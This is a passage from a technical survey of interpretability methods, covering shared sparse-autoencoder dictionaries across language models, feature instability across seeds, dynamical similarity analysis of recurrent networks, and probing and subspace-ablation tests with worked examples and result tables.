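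Dhimoila and colleagues measured the effect with artificial data. Each of two "views", standing in for two models, had 64 dimensions and combined 32 hidden factors, four of which were active in any example. Each view had its own random direction for every factor. In the partly shared case, eight factors had identical values in both views and the other 24 were private to each view. The researchers trained one autoencoder per view, sometimes adding a translation objective that rewarded it for rebuilding the other view. They counted a factor as recovered if some feature correlated with it at 0.8 or above, and a shared factor as matched if both autoencoders recovered it at the same position in their lists. The averages over five runs were:

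| Shared factors | Training | Fit ($R^2$) | Private factors recovered | Shared factors matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Reconstruction | 0.984 | – | 0.025 |
| All 32 | With translation | 0.978 | – | 0.975 |
| 8 | Reconstruction | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.025 |
| 8 | With translation | 0.847 | 0.988 | 0.975 |
| None | Reconstruction | 0.994 | 1.000 | – |
| None | With translation | 0.981 | 1.000 | – |

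In the partly shared case, an average of 0.025 means one factor out of 40 (eight factors in each of five runs). Reconstruction recovered every private factor, and the autoencoders fitted their own views almost perfectly, but nothing in their training made them put the same factor in the same position. Because the shared factors have identical values in both views, they could be paired afterwards by matching features' activations, provided that both autoencoders had recovered them. The translation objective instead builds the correspondence into training, but it lowered the fit from 0.994 to 0.847 in the partly shared case, while hardly lowering it when all or none of the factors were shared.

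The experiment also shows that a statistically significant correlation is weak evidence of a shared concept. When all the factors were shared and training used reconstruction alone, the two features at an average of 25.8 of the 32 positions correlated significantly but did not represent the same factor. This is probably because exactly four factors were active at a time, so each active factor made the others slightly less likely. With 20,000 test examples, even a correlation this weak can be significant. Matching two features therefore requires a correlation that is strong as well as significant.

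With three real vision models, training for one kind of agreement did not reliably produce the other. Dhimoila and colleagues calculated summary scores for each:

| Added training objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Concept consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |

A dictionary with more features than dimensions allows several combinations of features for the same activation vector, so one model's features can rebuild the other's activations without matching its features one to one. If each vector had only one such combination, perfect translation would imply perfect consistency.

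### One dictionary for four language models

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers aligned them at points where the tokens so far spell out the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Every feature has the same position in the dictionary for all four models, but its own direction in each.

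During half of the training, the four models' feature activations are rescaled so that no model dominates, then added up, and the features with the largest totals become active for all four. During the other half, the feature activations of one randomly chosen model determine which features are active for all four. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from the features of the other three.

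The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries, so sharing preserved 96.6% of the explained variance. The activations of its features were 1.8 times as correlated across models as those of features trained separately and matched afterwards.

Some of this agreement comes from the method. Selecting features jointly for all the models makes the same features active in each by construction, so their activations tend to correlate. Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected features for each model separately. SPARC, an earlier shared-dictionary method, had higher correlations than SharedSAE with joint selection but lower ones with separate selection. Switching from joint to separate selection also reduced SPARC's explained variance for Gemma from 63% to 25%. Dhimoila and colleagues found a similar problem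 with crosscoders, another kind of shared dictionary that adds the encoders' outputs. The crosscoders' concept-consistency score fell from 0.794 to zero when each encoder was used alone.

Even when each model's encoder selects features on its own, it has been trained to agree with the others. The result therefore shows that one dictionary can describe all four models well, but not that analyzing each model separately would have yielded the same features. Explained variance can also be high when the dictionary misses a concept with little variance, like the context in the running example. Ognev and colleagues partly addressed this by inserting the rebuilt activations into the models and measuring next-word prediction. On a scale where 0 means replacing the activations with their average and 1 means leaving them intact, the shared dictionary scored 0.957 and the separate ones 0.963. But missing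 a concept that is rarely needed would also have little effect on average prediction accuracy.

### Features that change with the random seed

Training an autoencoder twice on the same model can produce different features, so any difference between two models' dictionaries may come from the autoencoders rather than the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, differing only in their random starting weights, shared about 30% of their features.

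Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different random seed. The features' directions all lay in the same activation space, so the researchers could compare them directly. They counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

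The proportions depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. With an older design that penalizes total activation, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports on TopK autoencoders trained on a small Pythia model with three seeds per setting. About 64% of features were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. In the 256 setting, most features were rarely or never active.

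Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the reconstruction affected both the reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for those being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

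Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable features come from a subspace that all the autoencoders find but each divides differently. Suppose one autoencoder has three features in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three in the same plane, at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest features are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is only 0.5, too low to count as a match. But the two sets span the same plane, and the feature at 60° is the sum of those at 0° and 120°. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, neither set is better, and the random starting weights determine which one an autoencoder learns.

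They checked this explanation with 32-dimensional artificial data. Eighty features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds almost always recovered the 80 features individually, but a feature learned in the plane reappeared in another autoencoder only about a quarter of the time.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable features occupied about 59 to 65% as many effective dimensions as the layer has units, compared with 80% for the stable ones. The main directions of one seed's unstable features captured other seeds' unstable features about as well as those seeds' own main directions did. But a subspace with 60% of a layer's dimensions would reach 60% coverage by chance, so good coverage is less surprising here than it would be for a plane. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their directions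 in one autoencoder worked almost as well on the others, which is more specific evidence that these features tend to lie in the same region each time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that every unstable feature arises from a different division of a shared subspace.

Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable than isolated ones, which fits this account less easily. They had expected the opposite, because there are more ways to divide a crowded region. One possible explanation is that in a crowded region, some direction will pass the 0.7 threshold even if it represents something else. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing activations. Stable features and their best matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in the two settings with fewer active features, while the second-best matches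 had a median correlation of at most 0.03. Most of the stable matches are therefore real. This shows that crowding alone does not make a feature unstable, though shared subspaces could still be the source of the unstable features.

Testing whether features are stable can also reveal problems that human-readable descriptions don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features were stable, although their automatically generated descriptions could still score well.

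Comparing two autoencoders trained on the same model shows how many features fail to match only because the random seeds differ, and any comparison between models should take that rate into account. When a feature has no match in the other model's dictionary, a researcher can try to predict its activations from all of the other model's activations, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do for visual concepts. If the prediction succeeds, the second model encodes the concept linearly, but its autoencoder has divided the space into different features.

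## Comparing how activity changes over time in recurrent networks

A dictionary of features describes what a state contains but not which state comes next. The dynamics of a recurrent network are the rule that turns its current state and input into the next state. Two networks that follow the same rule can pass through different states, and similar states can also arise from different rules.

### Same points, different rules

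Suppose we have two networks with two units each. At every step, the first rotates its state by 90° about the origin and the second halves its state. If we start the first at (1, 0) and again at (0.5, 0), and record four states each time, we get the eight points (±1, 0), (0, ±1), (±0.5, 0) and (0, ±0.5). If we start the second at each of the four outer points and record two states each time, we get the same eight points. The two recordings therefore have the same principal components and an alignment index of 1, even though the first network's state keeps rotating and the second's shrinks toward the origin.

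Scores such as CKA, which match states row by row, can also fail. Suppose the second network also receives inputs that push it around the outer circle in time with the first. The two trajectories are then identical, so any comparison of states gives a perfect match. But the networks respond differently to a disturbance. If we push both states off course by 0.2, the first network is still off by 0.2 three steps later, while the second is off by only 0.025.

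Conversely, if we stretch the first network's second axis threefold, its trajectory becomes an ellipse, but the network still returns to its starting point every four steps. The rules before and after stretching are conjugate, which means a reversible map carries every trajectory of one onto a trajectory of the other.

### Dynamics that several tasks share

Researchers have studied shared dynamics mostly in networks that learn many short tasks taken from experiments on memory and decision-making. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained each network on 20 such tasks. The units formed clusters, and the networks could perform some tasks when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks.

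Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, looked for the dynamics behind this, using a similar set of 15 tasks. In one of them, MemoryPro, the network receives an angle as input, stores it after the input disappears, and responds in that direction when a "fixation" signal switches off. In MemoryAnti, it must respond in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies the task throughout.

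Driscoll and colleagues searched for fixed points, which are states that the rule leaves unchanged as long as the input is constant. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, they found one fixed point surrounded by a ring of others. Nearby states move onto the ring but not along it, so a position on the ring can store an angle. The inputs, and therefore the rule, are the same before the stimulus as during the memory period. But the network rests at the central point before the stimulus and on the ring afterwards, because the stimulus has moved its state.

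During the memory period, the ring lies in directions that don't affect the output. When the fixation signal switches off, the ring rotates into directions that do. To check that this was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input in small stages from its memory values to its response values and located the fixed points at each stage. The fixed points formed a ring at every stage, and the ring moved smoothly from one position to the other.

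They used the same method on a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, this time changing the task input gradually. Both tasks used the same memory ring, and the state's position on it depended on the response direction, so a stimulus at 0° in MemoryPro and one at 180° in MemoryAnti led to the same part of the ring. The state reached the ring differently in each task. While the stimulus was on, the network had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Changing the task input moved the unstable point, so the state went to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti. A small shift was enough to change the action, as with the coffee and tea trajectories, but in this case the fixed points explain the change.

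Limited capacity does not seem to explain the sharing, because networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared fixed points. But not every pair of tasks shares a subspace. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* examined 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. While the networks received the task cue, four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth task, in which the network has to remember options that appear one after another, used a nearly perpendicular subspace. The weights that carried the cues for the four overlapping tasks were also highly correlated, so similar inputs may explain some of that overlap.

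### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

Finding and tracing fixed points takes a lot of work and requires control over the network's inputs. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which uses recorded activity to estimate the rule for how each network's activity changes over time, then compares the rules.

The first step is to stack each state $x_t$ with copies of earlier states:

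$$h_t=(x_t,\;x_{t-\tau},\;x_{t-2\tau},\;\dots,\;x_{t-p\tau}),$$

where $\tau$ is the interval between copies and $p$ is their number. The reason is easiest to see if we record only the first unit of the turning network. Its values are 1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so a 0 is sometimes followed by −1 and sometimes by 1, and no rule can predict the next value from the current one. With one earlier value, the rule is simple: the next value is minus the previous one. Delayed copies can thus make up for units that nobody recorded. They also help with nonlinear networks, because a nonlinear rule can often be approximated by a linear one in a space with enough dimensions.

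The second step reduces the stacked states to their $r$ largest principal components, rescales these to equal variance, and uses regression to find the matrix $A$ that best predicts the next step:

$$v_{t+1}\approx A\,v_t.$$

The rescaling turns the ellipse in the earlier example back into a circle. Without it, the elliptical version of the turning network would be 2.11 from the original under the distance defined below, further than the halving network is.

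The last step looks for the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two rules as similar as possible, and measures the difference that remains:

$$d(A_1,A_2)=\min_{C^{\mathsf T}C=I}\|A_1-C A_2C^{\mathsf T}\|_F.$$

$C$ appears twice because a rule has both a starting state and a next state. $C^{\mathsf T}$ converts a state from the first network's axes to the second's, $A_2$ advances it by one step, and $C$ converts the result back.

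For the two example networks, the rules are

$$A_{\text{turn}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{halve}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Halving is the same in any set of axes, so the second matrix is the same for every choice of $C$. The entries of the difference are −0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5. Their squares add up to 2.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$, even though the two recordings contained the same eight points. Two networks whose activity rotates by 90° in opposite directions have a distance of 0, because a reflection turns one rule into the other.

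### Tests with known dynamics

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on both kinds of mismatch and compared it with the Procrustes distance, the gap that remains after rotating one network's states as close as possible to the other's.

One test used 240 networks with the same dynamics but differently shaped activity. The networks were trained to remember the latest pulse, 1 or −1, on each of three channels. Earlier fixed-point analysis had shown that networks solve this task with eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube, whatever their architecture. The Procrustes distance grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA distances were close to zero, and a classifier using them could identify the architectures barely better than chance.

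For the reverse test, they used three kinds of noisy network that accumulate evidence for a decision in different ways. One has two stable states, another has a line of stable states, and the third has a single stable state. They chose the inputs so that all three had the same average trajectory, much like the driven halving network above. The Procrustes distance could not separate the three kinds, but DSA classified them almost perfectly. DSA could separate them because noise pushes each run off the average path, and how a network recovers depends on its rule.

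DSA still gives a single score for the whole space, though, so it can hide which aspect of the dynamics differs. Suppose a network's activity rotates by 90° per step in one plane, which tracks the step of a task, and holds the context unchanged on a third axis. A second network rotates in the same way but loses half of the context at each step. A third network keeps the context but rotates by about 110° per step. The second and third networks are both at a distance of 0.5 from the first, but after five steps the second has only 3% of the context left, while the third still has all of it.

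### Networks that learn a task in parts

*Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compared DSA with CKA and the Procrustes distance in two tests. The first used simulated trajectories from the Lorenz equations, a standard model of chaotic motion. The researchers added different random noise to two copies of a trajectory and then reduced the noise to a quarter. Ideally, the measured dissimilarity would not change, since the underlying motion is the same. It changed by 0.017 for DSA, 0.039 for Procrustes and 0.045 for CKA.

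Guilhot and colleagues also mixed a second trajectory into one copy and gradually reduced its share. All three measures fell almost linearly, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for DSA, 0.97 for Procrustes and 0.96 for CKA. They call DSA's advantage very slight, and even this may overstate it, because they chose the number and spacing of DSA's delays by its performance on these simulations, while the other two measures have no such settings. Of the three measures, DSA also gave the highest dissimilarity to trajectories that differed only in noise, so its values are not on a ratio scale where 0 means "the same".

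The second test used trained networks. The full task was to compare two noisy inputs, wait, and choose the lower one. Its parts were choosing the higher input, choosing the lower one, and choosing after a delay. The reference networks learned the full task without restrictions. Other networks first trained on some or all of the parts and then learned the full task, in most cases with only their input weights free to change. Each training schedule had 72 networks.

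Driscoll and colleagues had found that networks build the dynamics of a combined task from those of its parts. Guilhot and colleagues therefore expected untrained networks to be least like the reference, networks trained on some of the parts to be closer, and networks trained on all the parts to be closest. DSA gave this order. CKA and Procrustes showed no significant differences between the groups, not even between untrained networks and those trained on all the parts. DSA was also the only measure for which networks with more similar dynamics had more similar accuracy, though differences in accuracy accounted for only about 12% of the variation in DSA.

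The evidence is stronger for the large differences than for the small ones. One of the two architectures tested showed no significant difference between partial and full pretraining. DSA showed whether two networks shared all, some or none of their training, but not how many parts they had in common. The researchers analysed the states recorded while the stimulus was on, so they left out the delay, when the memory part of the task matters most. A comparison limited to the delay might have separated the partially trained networks more clearly.

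Guilhot and colleagues then ran the same test on Mamba, a newer recurrent architecture. According to DSA, untrained Mamba models were about as similar to the reference as fully pretrained ones. The exceptions were models that had learned the full task through their input weights alone. They suggest that Mamba's hidden states already have rich enough dynamics for such simple tasks, so training mainly changes the layers that read them. This would resemble a reservoir network, in which the recurrent weights stay random and only the readout is trained.

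But CKA and Procrustes clearly distinguished untrained from fully pretrained Mamba models, the reverse of the result for ordinary recurrent networks, so training did affect the hidden states. Training may have changed the states without changing the rule, or DSA, with settings chosen on simulated trajectories, may have missed a change in the rule. Guilhot and colleagues describe the Mamba finding as exploratory.

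### Separating internal dynamics from the effect of input

DSA fits a single rule to activity that comes partly from the network and partly from its input, so two identical networks can look different if they receive different inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit the two contributions separately:

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+B\,u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, $B$ determines how it enters the state, and $A$ determines how the state would develop without it. An input that arrives now contributes $Bu_t$ to the next state, $ABu_t$ to the one after, then $A^2Bu_t$ and so on. InputDSA finds the rotation that best aligns these responses across the two networks,

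$$C^*=\arg\min_{C^{\mathsf T}C=I}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\|CA_1^iB_1-A_2^iB_2\|_F^2,$$

and then uses it to calculate two distances:

$$d_{\text{state}}=\|C^*A_1C^{*\mathsf T}-A_2\|_F^2,\qquad d_{\text{input}}=\|C^*B_1-B_2\|_F^2.$$

Two networks can therefore have similar internal dynamics but respond differently to input, or the reverse. Using the same rotation for both distances ensures that both comparisons align the networks in the same way.

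Huang and colleagues tested this with four simulated systems, made from every combination of two internal rules and two input matrices. Each system had 20 dimensions, only two of which were observed. They scored how well the distances grouped the systems that shared a component, where 1 means perfect separation. InputDSA scored 0.94 for the internal rule and 0.83 for the input matrix. A simpler way of fitting $A$ and $B$ scored 0.68 and 0.19. The simpler method does badly on the input matrix because some of the input reaches the two observed dimensions late, through the hidden ones, and the fit wrongly includes this delayed effect in the internal dynamics.

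They then compared networks trained to steer a simulated insect to the source of an odour. Of 15 networks, the five best responded to input in similar ways, and differently from the five worst, which never found the source. The internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly, though with only five networks in each group, this doesn't show that they were the same. The clearest difference was in the response to input, which a single DSA score could not have shown.

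The separation depends on the input varying independently of the state. In the earlier example, the input that pushes the halving network around the circle is a fixed linear function of its current state. The equation would fit a noise-free recording equally well with the true rule or with a 90° turn and no input. Huang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with inputs that multiply the state instead of adding to it.

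InputDSA also divides the dynamics by source, which may not match the aspects of a task. For example, the coffee-making network carries both the context and much of its information about the current step in its own state, so InputDSA would group both under internal dynamics.

### Information in subspaces that move

In most of the networks described so far, an aspect keeps the same direction for as long as the network uses it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that a network can work without keeping these directions fixed. They trained a reference network on a task, then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for activity from which linear regression could predict the reference network's activity. The penalty excluded the directions that the output reads, because those must agree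 if both networks answer correctly. They penalized a third network for similarity to either of the first two.

Penalising CKA or RSA would have left a loophole, because a network could copy the whole reference solution into a small subspace and fill its other dimensions with large, irrelevant activity. Qian and Pehlevan calculate that with $k$ shared dimensions, $P$ recorded states and enough irrelevant activity, CKA falls to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less. For three dimensions and 1,000 states, that is about 0.05. As in the example with the stretched context unit, CKA can be low even though one network contains everything the other does. The direction of prediction closes this loophole, because regression from the penalised network would still predict the reference perfectly.

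They used three tasks and also trained 40 ordinary networks on each, with different starting weights. These all found the usual solutions. On MemoryPro, they stored the angle on a ring of fixed points. The first penalised network had no such ring. Its activity rotated throughout the memory period, and the direction that best predicted the angle rotated with it. In another task, the network had to add up one of two inputs, depending on the context. A linear classifier could easily read the context from ordinary networks, but the first penalised network required a nonlinear classifier. In that network, the trajectories for the two contexts differed more in shape than in location.

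These solutions worked, though they were usually somewhat less accurate than the ordinary ones under the training conditions. On MemoryPro trials with a lot of noise and a long memory period, the first penalised network did better than the ordinary networks, but it did worse when the memory period was short.

The turning network shows what a moving code does to a comparison. Suppose it stores a memory of either +1 or −1 in its starting position on the first axis:

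| Step | State for memory +1 | State for memory −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

At every step, the two states are 2 apart and a single direction separates them perfectly. But both columns contain the same four points, so when the steps are pooled, the average difference between the memories is zero and no classifier, linear or not, can tell them apart from the state alone. A second network might hold the same memory on a fixed axis. At any one step, each network's states predict the other's perfectly, but a linear prediction fitted to all four steps together explains none of the variance.

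A larger subspace does not solve the problem. The plane of both axes always contains the memory, but it also contains the step, since the state moves around the plane from step to step. Neither the step nor the memory has its own subspace, so the Pythagorean split between a step subspace and a memory subspace is not possible here.

One remedy is to fit a separate direction at each step and measure the angles between them. Another is to estimate the rule and undo its effect. In this example, that means rotating each state back by 90° for every step since the start, which keeps the memory on the first axis. Both remedies require knowing how far each run has progressed, so runs that move at different speeds would have to be aligned first.

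It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Qian and Pehlevan had to push their networks away from the usual solution to get a moving code, and they studied only three simple tasks. But the usual solution to MemoryPro also changes its subspace once, when the ring turns towards the output at the start of the response, so directions fitted during the memory period may not capture the angle afterwards. Timing matters just as much when a researcher removes a subspace to see what it does. Removing the first axis from the turning network would erase the memory at steps 0 and 2 but leave it intact at steps 1 and 3.

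## Removing a subspace and measuring which ability fails

A classifier can read the context from a layer even if the network never uses that information. Earlier examples of unused information include traces of the path in untrained recurrent networks and hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. To test whether a network uses a subspace, researchers ablate it, or remove it from the running network, and measure which ability suffers.

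### Reading a property and depending on it

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a version of this test for language models, and *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists its steps. To find out whether a model uses syntax to predict the next word, a researcher first checks that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) can detect syntactic information. The researcher then removes that information and checks that this worsens predictions more than removing an equal amount of random information does. Finally, adding the syntactic information back should restore performance.

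A probe can decode a property from a model's activations even when removing that property doesn't hurt the model's performance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on balanced strings of brackets such as "([{}])". On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of the number of open brackets had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number, yet removing the directions the probe used did not lower the model's accuracy at all. But blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

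The model may still use the property despite such a null result, because the removal may be incomplete. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a layer that stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe reads the first coordinate, removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe then fails, but a new probe and the rest of the network can still read $y$ from the second coordinate.

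In the trained models that Jiang tested, a new probe also recovered the original accuracy in nearly every case after Jiang removed one probe direction. Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe did better than chance, or until 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions were gone. On two tasks, the models had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction. When Jiang removed the larger subspace, they lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model, compared with at most 4% for random subspaces of the same size.

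*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that removal failed similarly in larger language models. Removing ten directions that encode a text's language lowered the original probe's accuracy to 24–36% in three of four models. A retrained probe still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

Some readable information is unnecessary, though. In one of Jiang's models, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to chance, yet the model still solved the task. It may have kept a nonlinear code that the probe could not detect. A probe can also combine information the model uses with information it does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma 2. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on reversed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only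 the probe relied on reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%.

### Splitting a layer into blocks

If removing a subspace impairs an ability, this shows only that the network needs the subspace for that ability. The network may also need it for everything else. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain damage, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs one ability but spares another, and a second kind does the reverse.

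Saha and colleagues look for two subspaces with this property. They multiply the activation vector $h$ by a learned matrix $Q$ and divide the resulting coordinates into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder:

$$z=Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

To ablate function A, they set its block to zero and map the result back to the original units,

$$h'=Q^{-1}M_AQh,$$

where $M_A$ is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each coordinate in block A and 1 for every other coordinate. In a recurrent network they do this at every time step, so each new state develops from an altered one.

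They compare three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a group of units. A rotation can produce blocks that each combine all the units, but the corresponding subspaces must be perpendicular. With an invertible map, the subspaces need not be perpendicular, but there is a limit on how unevenly the map may stretch the space.

A two-unit layer shows why the last kind may be necessary. Suppose the layer encodes motion $m$ and colour $c$ as $(m+c,\;c)$. Later units read the colour from the second activation, and the motion by subtracting the second activation from the first. The matrix

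$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

turns the state into $(m, c)$. Zeroing $m$ and mapping back gives $(c, c)$, from which the later units read no motion and the correct colour. Zeroing $c$ gives $(m, 0)$, which removes the colour and leaves the motion intact. No rotation can do both. An orthogonal projection that spares colour has to remove the line along (1, 0), and one that spares motion has to remove the line along (1, 1). These lines are 45° apart, so they cannot be two blocks of the same rotation.

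For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train a linear readout from each block along with $Q$. Let $E_A$ be the error that the first readout makes on task A when it receives only block A, and $E_B$ the error that the second makes on task B from block B. They choose $Q$ by minimising

$$E_A+E_B+\lambda R(Q),$$

where $R(Q)$ is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, that keeps $Q$ within its family. The objective rewards each block for containing enough information to perform its task. It does not penalise copies of that information elsewhere, so the search could settle on one coordinate of Jiang's $(y, y)$ layer and leave the other in place. A weak effect of ablation therefore does not prove that no better subspace exists.

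They summarise the ablations in a double dissociation index (DDI). The selective drops, $s_A$ and $s_B$, are the accuracy each task loses when its own block is zero. The collateral drops, $c_A$ and $c_B$, are the accuracy each task loses when the other task's block is zero. If the smaller selective drop exceeds the larger collateral drop, the index is the difference between them,

$$\text{DDI}=\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B),$$

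and otherwise it is 0. One-way separation therefore scores 0. For example, if zeroing block A lowers only task A by 0.6, but zeroing block B lowers both tasks by 0.6, the index is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

### Two unrelated tasks in one recurrent network

Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues and focused on two that have little in common. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger.

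They trained some networks with softplus units, whose outputs are always positive, and others with tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. With softplus, 74% of the units varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. With tanh, only 30% did. The double dissociation indices were:

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by their variance in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
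| Best reordering found by a search | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Saha and colleagues count a response as correct if it falls within 36° of the target, so random responses are still right 20% of the time. The intact networks were right more than 95% of the time. Even if ablation reduced each task to random responses without affecting the other, the index would therefore be about 0.75 to 0.8, rather than 1. The softplus networks come close to this value, and the tanh networks get a little over halfway to it.

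Someone who ablated only groups of units would conclude that the softplus networks have separate machinery for the two tasks and the tanh networks do not. The rotation shows that the tanh networks also have partly separate machinery, but it is spread across the units, as in the rotated three-unit layer from the first section. An aspect can therefore be spread across all the units and still have a subspace that one ability depends on much more than another does.

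Using the same method, Saha and colleagues found almost no double dissociation between tasks that share a computation. They paired DM1 with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. But a one-way separation could also produce these low values. For example, removing a memory subspace might impair only the delayed version, while removing the comparison subspace would impair both.

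### When a rotation is not enough

A second experiment used ten tanh networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time. A context signal specifies which of the two to report. For unit groups and rotations, the index stayed near zero whether the blocks had 2 dimensions or 50. With invertible maps it reached 0.277 at 15 dimensions per block and then levelled off. The accuracies below, from the tests of the remainder block, show how the index arises:

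| Block set to zero | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The selective drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger collateral drop is 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Each decision has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time and the index could reach only about 0.37. The separation is therefore stronger than a value of 0.28 suggests. But the subspaces are probably not perpendicular, so the Pythagorean formula would not divide a distance in these networks exactly into a motion part and a colour part.

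The remainder also matters to both tasks. It may contain the context signal, which both decisions require, or further copies of the evidence. Saha and colleagues conclude that its information is shared or redundant, but they do not identify what that information is.

These networks also have readable directions that seem to have no effect. Linear regression found one axis that explained 77% of the variance in motion and another that explained 76% of the variance in colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the computation being spread over more dimensions. Their explanation fits the effect of the 15-dimensional blocks and Jiang's finding that information survives the removal of a single direction.

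### Content and style, syntax and meaning

For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues train the map on pairs of examples. To separate content from style, they redraw 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. The content block learns to place images of the same scene in different styles close together and other images further apart. The style block learns to do the same for images of different scenes in the same style.

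They then tested the blocks on 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes in 100 styles. For every image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many had the same style or content. The style ratio is the proportion of style matches in the style block divided by the proportion in the content block, and the content ratio is the reverse. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For the image model Swin-Base, the ratios were:

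| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| Rotation | 7.23 | 2.56 |
| Invertible map | 16.08 | 5.26 |

The blocks still overlapped considerably. When Saha and colleagues looked only at the nearest neighbour under the invertible map, the neighbour in the style block had the same content 69% as often as the neighbour in the content block. The neighbour in the content block had the same style only 14% as often as the one in the style block. Most other architectures improved similarly when an invertible map replaced reordering, but residual networks did not. For the 50-layer version, both ratios were only 1.17 even with an invertible map.

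For language models, one block learned to match sentences with the same grammatical template and the other to match paraphrases. The test used 627 new sentences. The advantage in the next table is the difference between the two blocks' success rates on one kind of match, divided by the success rate of the block trained for it. It is 0 if both blocks do equally well and 1 if only the intended block ever succeeds. These values are for the single nearest neighbour:

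| Model | Map | Syntax advantage | Meaning advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | Reordering | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
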